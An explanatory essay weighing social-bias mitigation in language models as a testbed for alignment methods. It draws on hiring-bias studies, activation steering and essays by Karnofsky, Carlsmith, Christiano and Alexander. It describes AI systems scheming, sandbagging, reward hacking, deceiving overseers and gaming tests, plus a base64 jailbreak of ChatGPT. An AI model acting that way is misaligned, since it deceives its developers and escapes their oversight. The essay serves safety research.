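# Whether bias mitigation is a useful testbed for alignment techniques

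## What bias is, and what a testbed can show

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes treat people differently because of race, gender or a similar attribute. Bias mitigation is the work of measuring and reducing these differences. Some researchers who worry about far more capable AI systems also work on bias, because it is a fault they can measure in today's models and use to test methods for overseeing and correcting AI. Others doubt that success on bias is evidence of anything about those more capable systems.

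### Alignment, oversight and steering

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers most fear an AI takeover that, in the terms of the essay *What Is It to Solve the Alignment Problem?*, runs flagrantly against the intentions and interests of the people who design and use the systems. The problem also includes smaller failures, such as a coding model that hard-codes the expected test results instead of writing a program that works.

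The word "alignment" also has a narrower use. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on curated examples and human preferences. Many papers call the second stage "alignment", though "post-training" is less ambiguous. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses the word in this sense, so its title refers to an effect of post-training, not to the larger problem.

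An oversight method is a way to find out whether a model is behaving badly. For example, a developer can have the model write out its reasoning before it answers (its chain of thought) and search that text for signs of misbehavior. The LessWrong forum post *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* describes this approach as a popular area of AI safety research.

A steering method changes what the model does. The simplest kind is an instruction in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several instructions that told a model screening résumés to keep race and gender out of its decisions. Training a model or editing its internal state can also steer it. Oversight and steering can succeed or fail separately. For example, a monitor may catch a fault that nobody knows how to correct,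 or an instruction may correct a fault without revealing its cause.

### Social bias and its namesakes

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural asymmetries of power. An experimenter can measure the disparities, but attributing them to those asymmetries is a claim about history, and it doesn't fit some of what models do very well. Wang and colleagues gave 29 models profiles of job candidates in 177 occupations, explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status, and estimated how much each attribute affected the hiring decision. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier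 field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants.

For testing a method, social bias can mean any difference in how a model treats people that is due to race, gender or a similar attribute, whichever group benefits. It does not matter for this purpose whether history explains the difference.

Gallegos and colleagues also formalize the idea as invariance. Let X₁ be an input that mentions a member of one social group, and X₂ the same input with another group substituted. A model M satisfies invariance if M(X₁) and M(X₂) are identical under some chosen measure. Group fairness is a looser standard that compares averages. If R(G) is, say, the rate at which members of group G get interviews, the gap between two groups must stay within a small tolerance, |R(G) − R(G′)| ≤ ε. A model can satisfy group fairness but not invariance,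 for instance by favoring men for half the jobs and women for the other half.

Statistical bias is a separate concept, as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out. It is the difference between a model's prediction and the truth. A résumé screener that scores every applicant five points too high is statistically biased but treats everyone alike. If a model perfectly predicts a prejudiced employer's choices, its predictions have no statistical bias, but they reproduce the employer's prejudice.

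Research on how models reason uses "bias" in another sense, for an irrelevant feature of the prompt that pushes a model towards an answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that reordering the options in multiple-choice examples is enough to do this. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, collected nine such effects, including a tendency to side with the user's stated opinion. Inconsistency also belongs here. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that some models answer yes both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. These are reasoning errors unrelated to who a person is. Research on them overlaps with research on social bias because both test whether a model's written reasoning gives the real cause of its answer,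 but a result about the order of options doesn't show how a model treats race.

### Decisions and associations

A biased decision changes what somebody gets, such as an interview or a loan, while a biased association links a group with an idea, such as "she" with nurse. Models learn from text that contains these associations. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* recounts that female terms occur more often near nursing words, and male terms near doctor words. Similar patterns appear even in children's books and television. Researchers measure these associations in a model by comparing probabilities, for example those of the words that could follow "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". In the notation of Gallegos and colleagues, a model is free of such associations if P(w|A₁) = P(w|A₂) for every neutral word w, where A₁ and A₂ are words for the two groups.

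Associations are easy to measure, but they may not be a good proxy for decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this for social class, rather than race or gender, using eight models and 30 Chilean surnames, ten of which carry upper-class connotations. Each model first distributed 100 probability points across status levels based on a surname alone. Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames clearly more high-status points than common ones, with a gap of 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under different surnames. In five models the effect of an elite name was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the other three showed no consistent elite advantage. The correlation between association and decision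 across models was 0.20, but eight models are too few to establish or rule out a real link.

A study of clinical prompts, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also found less bias in decisions than in associations, but about 66% of the valid decisions still followed a discriminatory pattern. In one case, ChatGPT-4o had to judge which of two patients, John (white) or Marcus (Black), was the adherent one. It picked John, although the prompt described neither man's behavior. The Chilean profiles gave the models four kinds of legitimate evidence, which probably explains part of the difference in results, because a stereotype is more likely to influence a decision when there is no other evidence. This explanation remains a guess, since the studies also differ in their models and in the groups they compare. Either way, a method that weakens the link between nurse and "she" needs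 a separate test on decisions.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Some oversight and steering methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Each layer of the network represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which it passes to the next layer. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. To find a direction for gender, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for inputs that signal a man, did the same for inputs that signal a woman, and took the difference between the averages (with some rescaling). Measuring how far an input's activations lie along such a direction is a form of oversight, and pushing them to a different point along it is steering.

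Experiments show that these directions affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a direction for expertise, and shifting activations along it changed how often models said yes to job candidates. The internal signals that influenced hiring also differed between demographic groups in cases where the decisions did not directly show a difference. An auditor who looked only at decisions would have missed this, though a difference that never affects a decision may not be a fault.

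Researchers must already know which concept they are looking for when they compute a direction, but not when they train a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given input, and to rebuild the activations from those few. A person then reads the texts that activate a feature and tries to label it. One feature might respond to legal language and another to women's names. The labels are interpretations and can be wrong, and some features can't be labeled. Sparse autoencoders are attractive for alignment because they may find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

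### Why researchers use testbeds

A testbed is a problem on which researchers try a method when they cannot yet test it directly on the problem that matters. Some of the AI systems of most concern do not exist yet. Others would be unsafe to test directly, because finding out whether a safeguard stops a dangerous act requires letting the system attempt it. Theory cannot replace these tests either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that the science of deep learning offers no theoretical guarantee of good behavior, and it leaves open whether a mathematical theory could ever cover open-ended use. It therefore recommends creating examples of misaligned behavior now, before anyone has built AGI (roughly, AI with the general abilities of a person), and practicing on those.

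*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares models that are deliberately given a flaw to laboratory mice. Medical researchers induce a disease in mice to test a treatment, and safety researchers can train a model with a hidden "backdoor", a trigger that sets off harmful behavior, to test whether their methods detect it. Social bias is different because researchers do not have to put it into the model.

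When a method works in a testbed, researchers may infer that it will also work on the target problem. Drugs that cure mice often fail in people, so this inference needs support. It depends on three conditions: the failure in the testbed is real, researchers can score it, and it resembles the target problem in the ways that affect whether the method works.

A bias mitigation method can only be tested on a model that has the bias. Wang and colleagues provide strong evidence that the bias is real. They found demographic effects in every model family they examined, and when they compared ten models before and after post-training, the advantage for women grew about fivefold. But researchers can't assume that bias will appear in any particular experiment. The Chilean study found almost none in its decisions, and Karvonen and Marks saw very little with the simple prompts of earlier research. They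 found differences of up to 12% in interview rates only after adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture.

Scoring a method requires ground truth, an answer known independently of that method. Ground truth is often missing for misbehavior that arises naturally in models, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as its reason for using deliberately induced cases instead. Bias researchers have a possible source of ground truth in the counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in a demographic signal, such as the name on a résumé.

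Even when the right answer is clear, a score can fail to distinguish it from a wrong one. In one question from *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model must say which of them is productive. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, chose the jogger. The benchmark's score is the share of answers that avoid the stereotype, so a model that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100%, and one that chose between the two at random would score about 50%. Without any mitigation, the Llama model scored 52%. A researcher who wants to know whether a method has removed bias or reversed it needs a different measure.

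Resemblance is harder to establish because it depends on the method. One method is to monitor a model's written reasoning. As *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* acknowledges, a model can settle a hiring question in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down, whereas a complicated plan to escape from a data center might force it to reason in writing. A monitor that misses the bias could therefore still catch the plan. For editing activations along a known direction, a different resemblance matters. This method works on race and gender partly because researchers know exactly which concepts the model should ignore, and they may not know this for other kinds of misbehavior.

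We can measure whether a bias is real and, with more difficulty, whether a score is sound. A screening model that marks down a résumé works in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of bad decisions is catastrophic, and it doesn't need a plan to do so. The systems that alignment researchers have in mind might be scheming, i.e. behaving well under observation in order to pursue hidden goals later. People disagree about whether the two are alike enough, in the ways a given method relies on, for its success with the screening model to count as evidence about a scheming system.

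## The case for using bias as a testbed

Researchers commonly test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Models often mention the hint only 20% to 40% of the time. Karvonen and Marks propose job applicant screening as another setting for this test, after finding that models whose decisions depended on race and gender mentioned neither in their reasoning.

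Tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint have drawn two complaints. First, the scenarios are often contrived, and developers have not worked hard to prevent the failure, whereas they would have in a realistic case of misalignment. Second, models mention the hint fairly often, which suggests that little stops them from doing so. A model that planned to kill everyone would probably be far more reluctant to write that down than to admit that it saw a hint. Testing whether a monitor could catch such a plan therefore requires something that models keep out of their reasoning. Demographic bias may qualify, although a model could also leave race out because it can't tell that race affected its answer.

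### A failure that nobody planted

Researchers can easily make a biased model. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to teach a small chat model to approve or reject loans by simple rules, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes like nationality or gender and rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. The researchers describe this work as incomplete, but the design has a clear advantage because they chose the rules and therefore know what drives the model's decisions.

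The disadvantage is that the training may also have caused the model to leave nationality out of its explanations. If the reward depended on the model's decisions and not on its explanations, training would not have taught it to mention nationality. A model that became biased in some other way might disclose the bias more often. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by testing models that companies had already released, without further training.

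Prompts can be artificial too. *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting* lists social biases, repeated patterns and the user's apparent views as influences that researchers can use to push a model towards wrong answers. Such experiments show what a model's reasoning leaves out when the prompt is designed to mislead it. The contradictory answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* came from naturally worded questions, so they are harder to dismiss as products of the test. The hiring experiments fall between the two, because the researchers did not plant the bias but did vary the prompts until it appeared.

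Karvonen and Marks also argue that hiring bias resembles realistic misalignment because AI companies have put substantial effort into reducing race and gender bias. A company that releases a dangerous model will presumably have trained it to behave well and tested it, so any remaining misbehavior will be a kind that the training didn't remove and the tests didn't catch. The models in the hiring study fit this description fairly well. They treated applicants almost equally in the simple tests used in earlier research, which Karvonen and Marks suspect is a result of the companies' efforts, and showed bias only in more realistic conditions.

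This reason is weaker if the companies' own training produced some of the bias. Wang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the advantage for women, so the bias may partly be a side effect of training rather than something that survived it. People also dispute whether the companies want to remove a bias in this direction.

### Real applicants and cheap experiments

Companies already use AI to screen real applicants. Karvonen and Marks point to LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed 4 million applications screened by an AI tool found bias against Black and Asian candidates. The models in the hiring experiments instead favored Black candidates. These results don't necessarily conflict, because screening tools may not be language models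 and real applicants differ in more than race. But they show that an experiment can't establish which groups a deployed tool favors.

Deployment has two advantages for a testbed. Researchers can copy the conditions in which people use the system instead of guessing them. The work also helps applicants, even if researchers learn nothing from it about more dangerous systems. That practical benefit matters especially for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, because critics often complain that the field has produced few practical tools. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by editing activations where instructions had failed, and they regard their method as one of the best answers to that complaint so far.

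Hiring also offers a way to test human oversight, since a manager often makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendations. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers simulated different levels of racial bias in a model's recommendations about equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Reviewers tended to adopt the bias unless it was obvious. Any safety plan that relies on a person to approve an AI system's decisions could fail in the same way, and in this experiment researchers could set the level of bias and see when people noticed it.

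Experiments on bias are also easy to run on models. For at least fifty years, social scientists have studied discrimination in hiring, housing and other areas by sending out applications that differ only in a name. They must wait for employers to reply, and they can't ask the same employer to judge the same résumé afresh under another name. Researchers can do this thousands of times with a model. Karvonen and Marks needed only 111 real résumés for one part of their study. A swapped name may change more than race or gender, but that is a separate problem.

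Because the measurements are easy to run, researchers can repeat them on models of many sizes to learn how a steering method's effect changes as models grow. They have done this with plain instructions. On a standard benchmark of questions about social groups, larger models were more biased without instructions but better at reducing their bias when told to. Another experiment measured the correlation between a model's use of female pronouns for an occupation and the real share of women in it. Without instructions, the correlation stayed near 0.5 at every size. As models grew, it moved towards 0 when they were told not to rely on gender bias and towards 1 when they were told to match the employment statistics, so larger models were easier to steer in either direction. This trend is relevant to alignment, although it comes from models that had no apparent reason to resist the instructions.

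### A known target

In hiring, researchers know that the model should ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that other applications often lack such a clear target, and that interpretability methods have often done worse than prompting in those applications.

Known biases are useful even for testing methods that search for unknown faults, because a method's new findings are much more credible if it also finds the biases already known. One automated search covers hiring, loans and university admissions. It flags a concept if changing it significantly affects a model's decisions but the model's reasoning never cites it as a justification. Across six models, the search found the biases earlier researchers had identified by hand, including gender, race, religion and ethnicity. It also flagged influences that nobody had reported before, such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish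 and the formality of the writing.

However, the reasons for using bias partly conflict with one another. The features that make bias convenient to study also make it less like the problem that alignment researchers want to solve, because hidden misalignment would be hard to measure and researchers might not know in advance which variable to look for.

### Starting with easy cases

Before the hiring study, Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic had argued for starting with convenient cases anyway. His argument begins with the problem of overseeing models that developers train partly on people's approval of their outputs. A model that does what people want will score well, but so will one that has learned to produce whatever the evaluators approve of. If their outputs look equally good, an overseer has to find out how each model arrives at them.

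Marks simplifies this to a problem about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An overseer must work out which of two classifiers would be more accurate on the full range of the task. The overseer has only an ambiguous set of inputs, on which the classifiers are behaviorally identical, meaning they give the same answer to each one. Their answers on these inputs can't show which is better, so the overseer has to examine their activations.

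Gender is an easy example of a spurious cue, a signal that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the model should rely on. Suppose a classifier has to identify people's professions from short biographies, but in the available data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier that uses only gender will score exactly as well as one that uses the information about the profession. It would misclassify male nurses, but the data contain none.

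Marks is interested in harder problems with the same structure. In one, an AI system guards a vault, and the overseer wants to know whether the contents are safe. One classifier predicts whether they are safe, while another predicts whether the cameras will show that they are. The two agree until somebody tampers with the cameras. An even harder problem is choosing between a classifier that detects whether a statement is true and one that detects whether smart people believe it. These agree on every statement that people can reliably check. Marks expects his current approach to fail completely on this problem, because the internal features for "true" and "smart people believe it" might be as hard to tell apart as the two classifiers.

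Marks begins with gender because the tools for reading activations are still crude. Such tools are most useful where a model's behavior is uninformative but its internal features are easy to recognize, as with a feature that responds to female pronouns. The vault case may be similar, since the overseer needs to learn only whether the classifier's answer depends on the cameras, and Marks considers this nearly as valuable as solving the general problem. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to help, even a vague understanding of a model should already be useful for something.

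For this argument, bias has to meet far fewer conditions than it does for the hiring proposal. The data can be artificial, no developer needs to have tried to fix the fault, and any other easily recognized concept could replace gender. But the problems must form a sequence, so that a tool that works on gender can be improved until it works on the vault. Marks's own prediction about truth and belief suggests that the sequence may have a gap.

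### Bias as evidence of poor control

In 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the essayist Scott Alexander made another argument about bias, one that doesn't involve trying out methods. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from saying that it loved racism. Its main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Users still found ways around this training. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was written in base 64, which encodes data as text.

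OpenAI cared about this rule, used the best techniques available and could not enforce it. Alexander's conclusion rested on that failure, not on how much anyone minds an offensive chatbot. He would have worried less if the companies had been saving a better technique for more powerful systems, but people who worked on the problem told him the companies had none.

He expected OpenAI to fix most of the embarrassing answers eventually. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and correct about 6,000 failures to halve the rate of new ones. OpenAI could make many more corrections. But a rate that keeps halving may never reach zero, and failures that are tolerable in a chatbot would be unacceptable in a system that could cause a disaster with a single mistake. A sufficiently capable system could also be scheming, in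 which case its trainers would find nothing to correct.

Alexander thinks that even successful training can have the wrong effect. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and a model that learns to meet one of these goals may sacrifice another. His example is ChatGPT, which avoided saying plainly that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded potentially offensive.

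Alexander was writing about what a chatbot says, but a model that never produces a racist sentence can still mark down résumés because of race. Karvonen and Marks make a similar argument about a model's hiring decisions. Racial and gender biases are among those that developers understand best and have prioritized, yet adding a description of the employer's culture brought them back. Karvonen and Marks infer that biases which have received less attention probably persist too.

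The hiring results are in one respect better evidence of poor control than ChatGPT's failures. Many of the people who got ChatGPT to break its rules were trying to, so in those cases it was doing what the user wanted. In the hiring experiments, the model discriminated even though the prompt told it not to.

### How the two arguments come apart

A person can accept bias as evidence of poor control but reject it as a testbed, or the reverse. Even if no method for reducing bias would work on a scheming system, ChatGPT's failures would still show that OpenAI could not enforce a rule it cared about, and someone who doubts the value of bias research could find that alarming.

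The loan model with the Canadian rule shows the reverse. Researchers deliberately trained the bias into it, so the bias isn't evidence that they lacked control. They can still use the model to test a monitor because they know what its reasoning should mention.

Progress on bias also affects the two arguments differently. If a company removes hiring bias by editing activations, it has shown that it can enforce this rule, at least in the cases it tested, which weakens the evidence of poor control. For those who treat bias as a testbed, the same result is a reason to try activation editing on other kinds of misbehavior. If every method fails, the evidence of poor control is stronger, and researchers learn which methods not to rely on.

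Whether companies tried to remove a bias matters most to the argument about control. A company that never tried, or was content to keep the bias, has not failed to control its model. Its model can still be used to test faithful reasoning, because the bias still affects decisions and the reasoning still omits it. But the test is weaker, because the bias does not resemble a fault that survived serious attempts to remove it, and that resemblance was one of the main reasons to prefer hiring decisions to hints about a Stanford professor.

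## The case against: no goals, no deception, low stakes

In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Stephen Casper of MIT argues that work on today's AI problems, including bias, will help people deal with more dangerous ones. He finds it hard to imagine current applications going very well without people developing tools they could reuse. But most of his technical examples come from areas other than bias. Self-driving cars would require better ways to handle anomalies, and recommender systems would require better ways to infer what people truly want. He expects work on discriminatory AI to contribute mainly to law and regulation, through definitions of harm, ways for people to seek redress, and a bureaucracy that might later slow the release of risky systems. One commenter agreed with much of this but said some problems, including detecting deception, would be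 hard to study in current applications.

Suppose researchers remove bias from a screening model by editing its activations, and conclude that similar editing would make a far more capable system safe. They are assuming that a fault stays fixed once they block its cause, that a system that passes their tests will also behave well outside them, that people can correct any remaining errors in time, and that people can recognize those errors. All four assumptions are roughly true of the screening model. Critics give reasons to doubt each of them for the more capable system, although most were writing about AI safety in general and their arguments apply to bias only by extension.

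### Habits and goals

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* defines an AI system's aims as states of the world that it makes calculations and plans towards. A chess program aims for checkmate in this sense, and if it loses its queen, it looks for another way to win. Nobody has shown that a screening model that favors women is planning for a workforce with more women. Its bias looks more like a habit of shifting its answers in response to certain inputs. If researchers stop those inputs from affecting its answers, the model doesn't look for another way to get women hired.

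A habit such as racial bias can have several triggers. *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* describes a version of the hiring experiment in which researchers removed the applicants' names and signaled race through the colleges they had attended. Deleting names would not have been enough to hide race from the model. But the model had already learned the link between colleges and race, so researchers could look for it there. A system that plans could also find ways to reach its goal that neither it nor anyone else had used before.

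*Deep Deceptiveness* argues that if deceiving people would serve an AI system's objectives, training the system to avoid deceptive thoughts doesn't change that. A more capable system may discover the same advantage through more abstract reasoning that the training never covered. Early success would therefore be weak evidence, according to the essay, because making AI systems honest may look easy while they are still immature. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* makes a similar argument about power. A system's good goals must keep it from seeking power as a means to its ends, and this becomes harder as the system gets better at working out which means are effective.

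If these arguments are right, researchers can't infer from a bias experiment that blocking the cause of a behavior will keep it from returning. A biased model doesn't try to restore its bias, so the experiment doesn't test whether the fix would withstand such an attempt.

The objection matters less for methods that only detect a fault, and some of the faults that worry alignment researchers don't involve goals either. In Marks's vault example, a classifier that relies on the cameras has no goals, but overseers would still want a tool that detected this reliance.

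The objection also applies only to techniques that succeed at reducing bias. If activation editing can't remove a habit, it is unlikely to stop a system that actively searches for ways around the edit. Monitoring written reasoning may be an exception. It could miss bias in a hiring decision but still catch an escape plan, since a model may need to write out the plan but not the decision.

### Tests that a model could game

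In a 2025 essay on using AI to automate alignment research, Joe Carlsmith describes roughly what a system needs before it can scheme, i.e. hide its goals behind good behavior. It must be aware of its own situation, for example that it is an AI whose developers are testing it. It must also be able to make and act on plans, and have long-term goals about how the world turns out. Such a system might sabotage its work for people or deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

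A model can be biased without having goals or deceiving anyone. Researchers aren't sure that the models in the hiring experiments "knew" that race was affecting their decisions. If a model treats swapped names differently in 5% of realistic test cases, it will probably do so about as often in similar cases after deployment, because the bias gives it no reason to influence the test result. A scheming system's test results would depend partly on what it wanted its developers to believe, so they could not infer from good results that it would behave well elsewhere.

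Karnofsky illustrates the difficulty with an AI system whose developers find fewer incidents of deception after changing its training. The system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until an investigation exposed his doping.

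He describes a "King Lear problem", which arises even if an AI system really behaves well while people are in control. Lear gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him, and learned what they thought of him only after he had lost his power. Similarly, developers can observe how a system behaves while they are able to shut it down, but they can't safely give it a real opportunity to overpower humanity and see what it does. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen cars that turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. But regulators could test the cars on the road, and there is no acceptable equivalent for a system that might seize power.

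Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety, where test crashes predict fairly well what happens in real ones. He says this is already true of some AI faults, such as toxic language. He doesn't discuss social bias, but it seems to belong in the same category. If so, its resemblance to car safety makes bias convenient to study but also a poor guide to systems that could game their tests. Karnofsky would prefer to study AI systems that show early versions of deception, even if researchers have to train them to deceive. Few such systems existed when he wrote the essay, though he expected that to change.

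The contrast with car safety is less sharp in the hiring experiments, where the models were nearly fair in simple tests and biased in realistic ones. This superficially resembles what Volkswagen's engines did, but it can be explained without deception. A commenter on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* suggested that a model told to screen résumés for a particular company imitates the biased software it expects that company to use. One of the researchers found this plausible but had no good explanation for why telling the model that the company would interview only the top 10% of candidates often raised the bias from about 2% to 10%.

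Machine learning researchers call a systematic difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now faces a "distributional shift." Karnofsky regards the King Lear problem as arguably the most inconvenient shift possible, because the system's behavior may change exactly when it becomes able to defeat humanity. Adding a company's name to a hiring prompt is a much milder shift. It can show whether a method still works under new conditions, but not whether the method would work on a system that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

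Carlsmith considers AI systems that are actively adversarial separately from those that aren't. If a system isn't adversarial, researchers can examine its work directly and also study the process that produced it, for example by looking at the system's internals or checking whether its good behavior on tasks that are easy to evaluate carries over to harder ones. A scheming system could corrupt the evidence from its behavior, and perhaps from its internals if it could manipulate them. Researchers would then have to rely much more on checking the work itself. Since bias doesn't require scheming, researchers studying bias may never encounter this problem.

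How serious this objection is depends on the method. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model to write down what it is doing, but researchers who compute a direction for race from a model's activations don't. Karnofsky thinks it would be quite a bit harder for a system to arrange its internals misleadingly than to behave deceptively, although he allows that a system far more capable than people might manage it. The possibility of deception is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss bias experiments that edit activations than those that monitor written reasoning, at least for systems that can't manipulate their own activations.

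Many serious failures would also involve no scheming. Carlsmith's examples include reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get a good evaluation, perhaps by bypassing the tests meant to check its code. Another is sycophancy, where someone might ask an AI system for help with an overall research plan, get an answer that plays to the flaws in their own thinking, and fail as a result.

These failures matter because Carlsmith hopes to use AI systems for a huge amount of alignment research, including research on detecting schemers. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to match top human researchers wouldn't be either. If he is right about those first systems, methods that work only on non-scheming models would still be very useful. Bias would be a reasonable place to try such methods, though researchers would have to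 test whether success on bias carries over to reward hacking or sycophancy.

A system could also pass its tests honestly and become dangerous later. *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, uses the example of an AI system that learns the Earth is round. The system learns this because it has become smarter and better at working out the truth from small hints, not because it was waiting for its overseers to stop watching. If it worked out that deceiving people would serve its aims, its honesty in earlier tests would be little comfort. Rewording a hiring prompt doesn't reproduce this kind of change either.

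### What low stakes means

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. If a system in a low-stakes setting starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behavior before anything irreversible happens.

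Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose a system makes T decisions in sequence. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single output can make to this value. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, so that the system making decision t + k has learned from all the data up to t. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The goal is to keep the total loss over all T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to at most ρk√T, up to a constant factor.

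Because Uₜ assumes that the system behaves well after step t, the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, each of which is at most ρ. A system that learns from its mistakes should lose less over time. For mathematically simple (convex) learning problems, a known theorem gives the √T. Christiano can't prove the same for neural networks but thinks it's reasonable to expect something similar. If k is 1 and we ignore the constant, the total loss over 10,000 decisions would be about 100ρ, compared with 10,000ρ if the system made the worst possible choice every time. That is an average of 1% of ρ per decision, and the average would keep falling as the system made more decisions.

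Hiring fits this definition even though a rejection can mean months without work, because the definition only requires that one applicant's loss be small compared with everything at stake in perhaps millions of decisions. An auditor usually can't tell from a single rejection whether race played a part. But if interview rates for two groups of otherwise similar applicants differ by five percentage points, the auditor can distinguish the gap from chance after a few thousand applications. The developers can then retrain the model.

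People can stop the harm from a biased hiring tool only if somebody checks for it. Stanford researchers found racial bias in 4 million applications that an AI tool had already screened. When an audit comes that late, the tool has already made many decisions and the harm is large. Even so, the harm builds up over many separate decisions, and people can still stop it.

Developers don't have this time with a system that could cause a catastrophe. Alexander similarly argued that ChatGPT's occasional failures would be unacceptable in a system that could cause a disaster with one mistake. In Christiano's terms, ρ for such a system is as large as everything at stake, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Researchers therefore can't infer that the system is safe enough from the fact that its errors are now rare. Christiano himself asks whether the low-stakes assumption dismisses the central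 concerns of AI safety, since so many of them involve abrupt and irreversible harm.

He argues first that the alignment problem divides roughly into a low-stakes part and the problem of handling catastrophes, and that only the low-stakes part is clearly defined so far. Solving it would be progress, and researchers who got stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the whole problem anyway. Second, he expects some of the work to carry over to handling catastrophes. Setting a good objective for a system probably requires finding out what the system knows, which would also help expose a system that knows it is planning something treacherous.

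One commenter on Christiano's essay has since claimed that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. If so, researchers would learn little about the remaining problems from another success in hiring. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the hiring results, in which bias persisted in models from companies that had made substantial efforts to reduce it.

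Christiano also answers that a world of low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand the pieces. This is a good defense of studying low-stakes problems, but a weaker defense of studying bias, because people can usually understand what is wrong with a biased hiring decision.

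### Errors that people can recognize

Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* points out that a company's decisions about how its model should behave are relatively transparent, because anyone can run the model many times and see what it does. He is explaining why those decisions attract so much scrutiny, but this also applies to bias. Anyone with access to a screening model can swap the names on some résumés and compare how many get interviews. If the model accepts a résumé under one name and rejects it under another, people can see the problem without special expertise.

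People may not be able to judge the work of AI systems much more capable than they are. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews or work trials but can't check references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money and power for themselves, and the child can't reliably tell them apart. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone divided the task into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points.

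Researchers who test a method on bias can find out whether it worked, but when nobody can judge a system's work, its developers can't tell a method that improves the work from one that only makes it look better. Rewarding the system for work that people like may even be harmful. *How to solve deception and still fail* warns that training for human approval normally teaches AI systems to deceive people, because deception is a more reliable way to win approval.

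However, biased decisions are easy to recognize only for someone who can compare them. A manager who sees a recommendation about one applicant can't tell whether the model would have made the same recommendation under another name. In the University of Washington experiment, reviewers tended to follow biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious. Researchers could therefore show the overseer only single decisions, along with a tool such as a reading of the model's activations, and withhold the matching résumés. The overseer would have to judge whether each decision was biased without that comparison, and the researchers could use the withheld résumés to score the judgments.

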